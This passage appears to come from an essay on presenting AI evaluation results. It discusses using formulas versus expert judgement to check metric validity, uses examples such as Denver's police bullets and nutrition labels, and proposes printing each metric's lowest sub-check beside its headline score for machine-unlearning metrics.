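Different readers may need different displays. Reuel and colleagues' evaluation cards have separate modes for research and policy audiences, and the team interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy specialists about which details they needed. Testing whether the modes improve decisions would require giving readers a choice in which one option is known to be better.

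### When there is no outcome to predict

We know that formulas predict grades better than experts do because someone later recorded the grades. Validity checks often have no such outcome to compare against, since nobody can look up how valid a metric turned out to be. Dawes would still use a formula. For example, a university that wants to admit students who will have fulfilling careers can't measure that outcome for decades, but it can add up signs that probably predict it.

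Part of this argument also applies to validity checks. If an evaluator gives different verdicts on two metrics with the same sub-scores and intended use, either the evaluator was inconsistent or at least one verdict depended on something outside the profile. A formula removes the inconsistency, but it can be consistently wrong, and the evaluator may never find out without an outcome to check the scores against.

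Dawes's condition for using a sum is that a higher value on each variable predicts a better outcome, whatever the other values are. The forgetting score for unlearned models breaks this condition, because forgetting too much reveals the deletion. An expert who knows this could judge a profile better than a formula could if its score always rises with more forgetting.

A formula can help people separate facts from priorities even when they disagree about what matters. In the 1970s, Denver's police wanted a new bullet, and each side of the resulting dispute brought in ballistics experts to defend its preferred bullet. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should do and had the experts rate each bullet on three criteria, which were stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree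 on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. The city adopted a bullet that dominated the old one, meaning it was better on all three criteria. The weights mattered only for choosing among the eight bullets that no other bullet dominated.

AI evaluators could sometimes create the missing outcome. In the unlearning audit, experts could choose a metric from the profiles while a formula chose one from the same sub-scores. A separate team could then attack a new set of unlearned models and record which metric had better predicted the knowledge they recovered.

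### Showing a score and part of the profile

Kuncel and colleagues expect people to keep relying on experts, so they suggest compromises. Employers could use a formula to narrow down a long list, let experts make limited adjustments to its results, or show decision-makers both the formula's result and the experts' judgment, with an explanation of any difference. They also recommend recording the reason for each departure from the formula, so that researchers can later check whether the departures helped. Under this approach, an evaluator who learns that a benchmark's questions leaked into training data could overrule a good total but would have to record why.

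A simpler compromise is to print the lowest check next to the headline score. For three of the unlearning metrics, that would look like this:

| Metric | Headline score | Lowest check |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Memorization | 0.782 | stability under relearning, 0.605 |
| Paraphrased Probability | 0.782 | faithfulness, 0.707 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.542 | stability under relearning, 0.234 |

The last column gives an auditor a reason to choose between the two tied metrics. The format works only if the scales are comparable. On HELM Lite, for example, translation might be the lowest check for nearly every model because of how BLEU works, so naming the test on which a model ranks worst would be more useful.

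Adding detail to a headline score doesn't guarantee a better label. The Health Star Rating, which combines stars with the amounts of several nutrients, did worse than Nutri-Score's single letter. But the labels also differed in colour, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the extra numbers, and fewer participants remembered seeing the stars (57%) than Nutri-Score (69%).

Readers can also read more into a display than the data support. *Evaluation of a new design solution for the visualisation*, a study of hospital comparisons, found that people often used a chart of estimates and confidence intervals to rank the hospitals, although the chart could only show whether each one was better than average, about average or worse. A leaderboard that prints headline scores and lowest checks to three decimal places encourages the same mistake, so it should probably group systems whose differences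 are within the measurement error.
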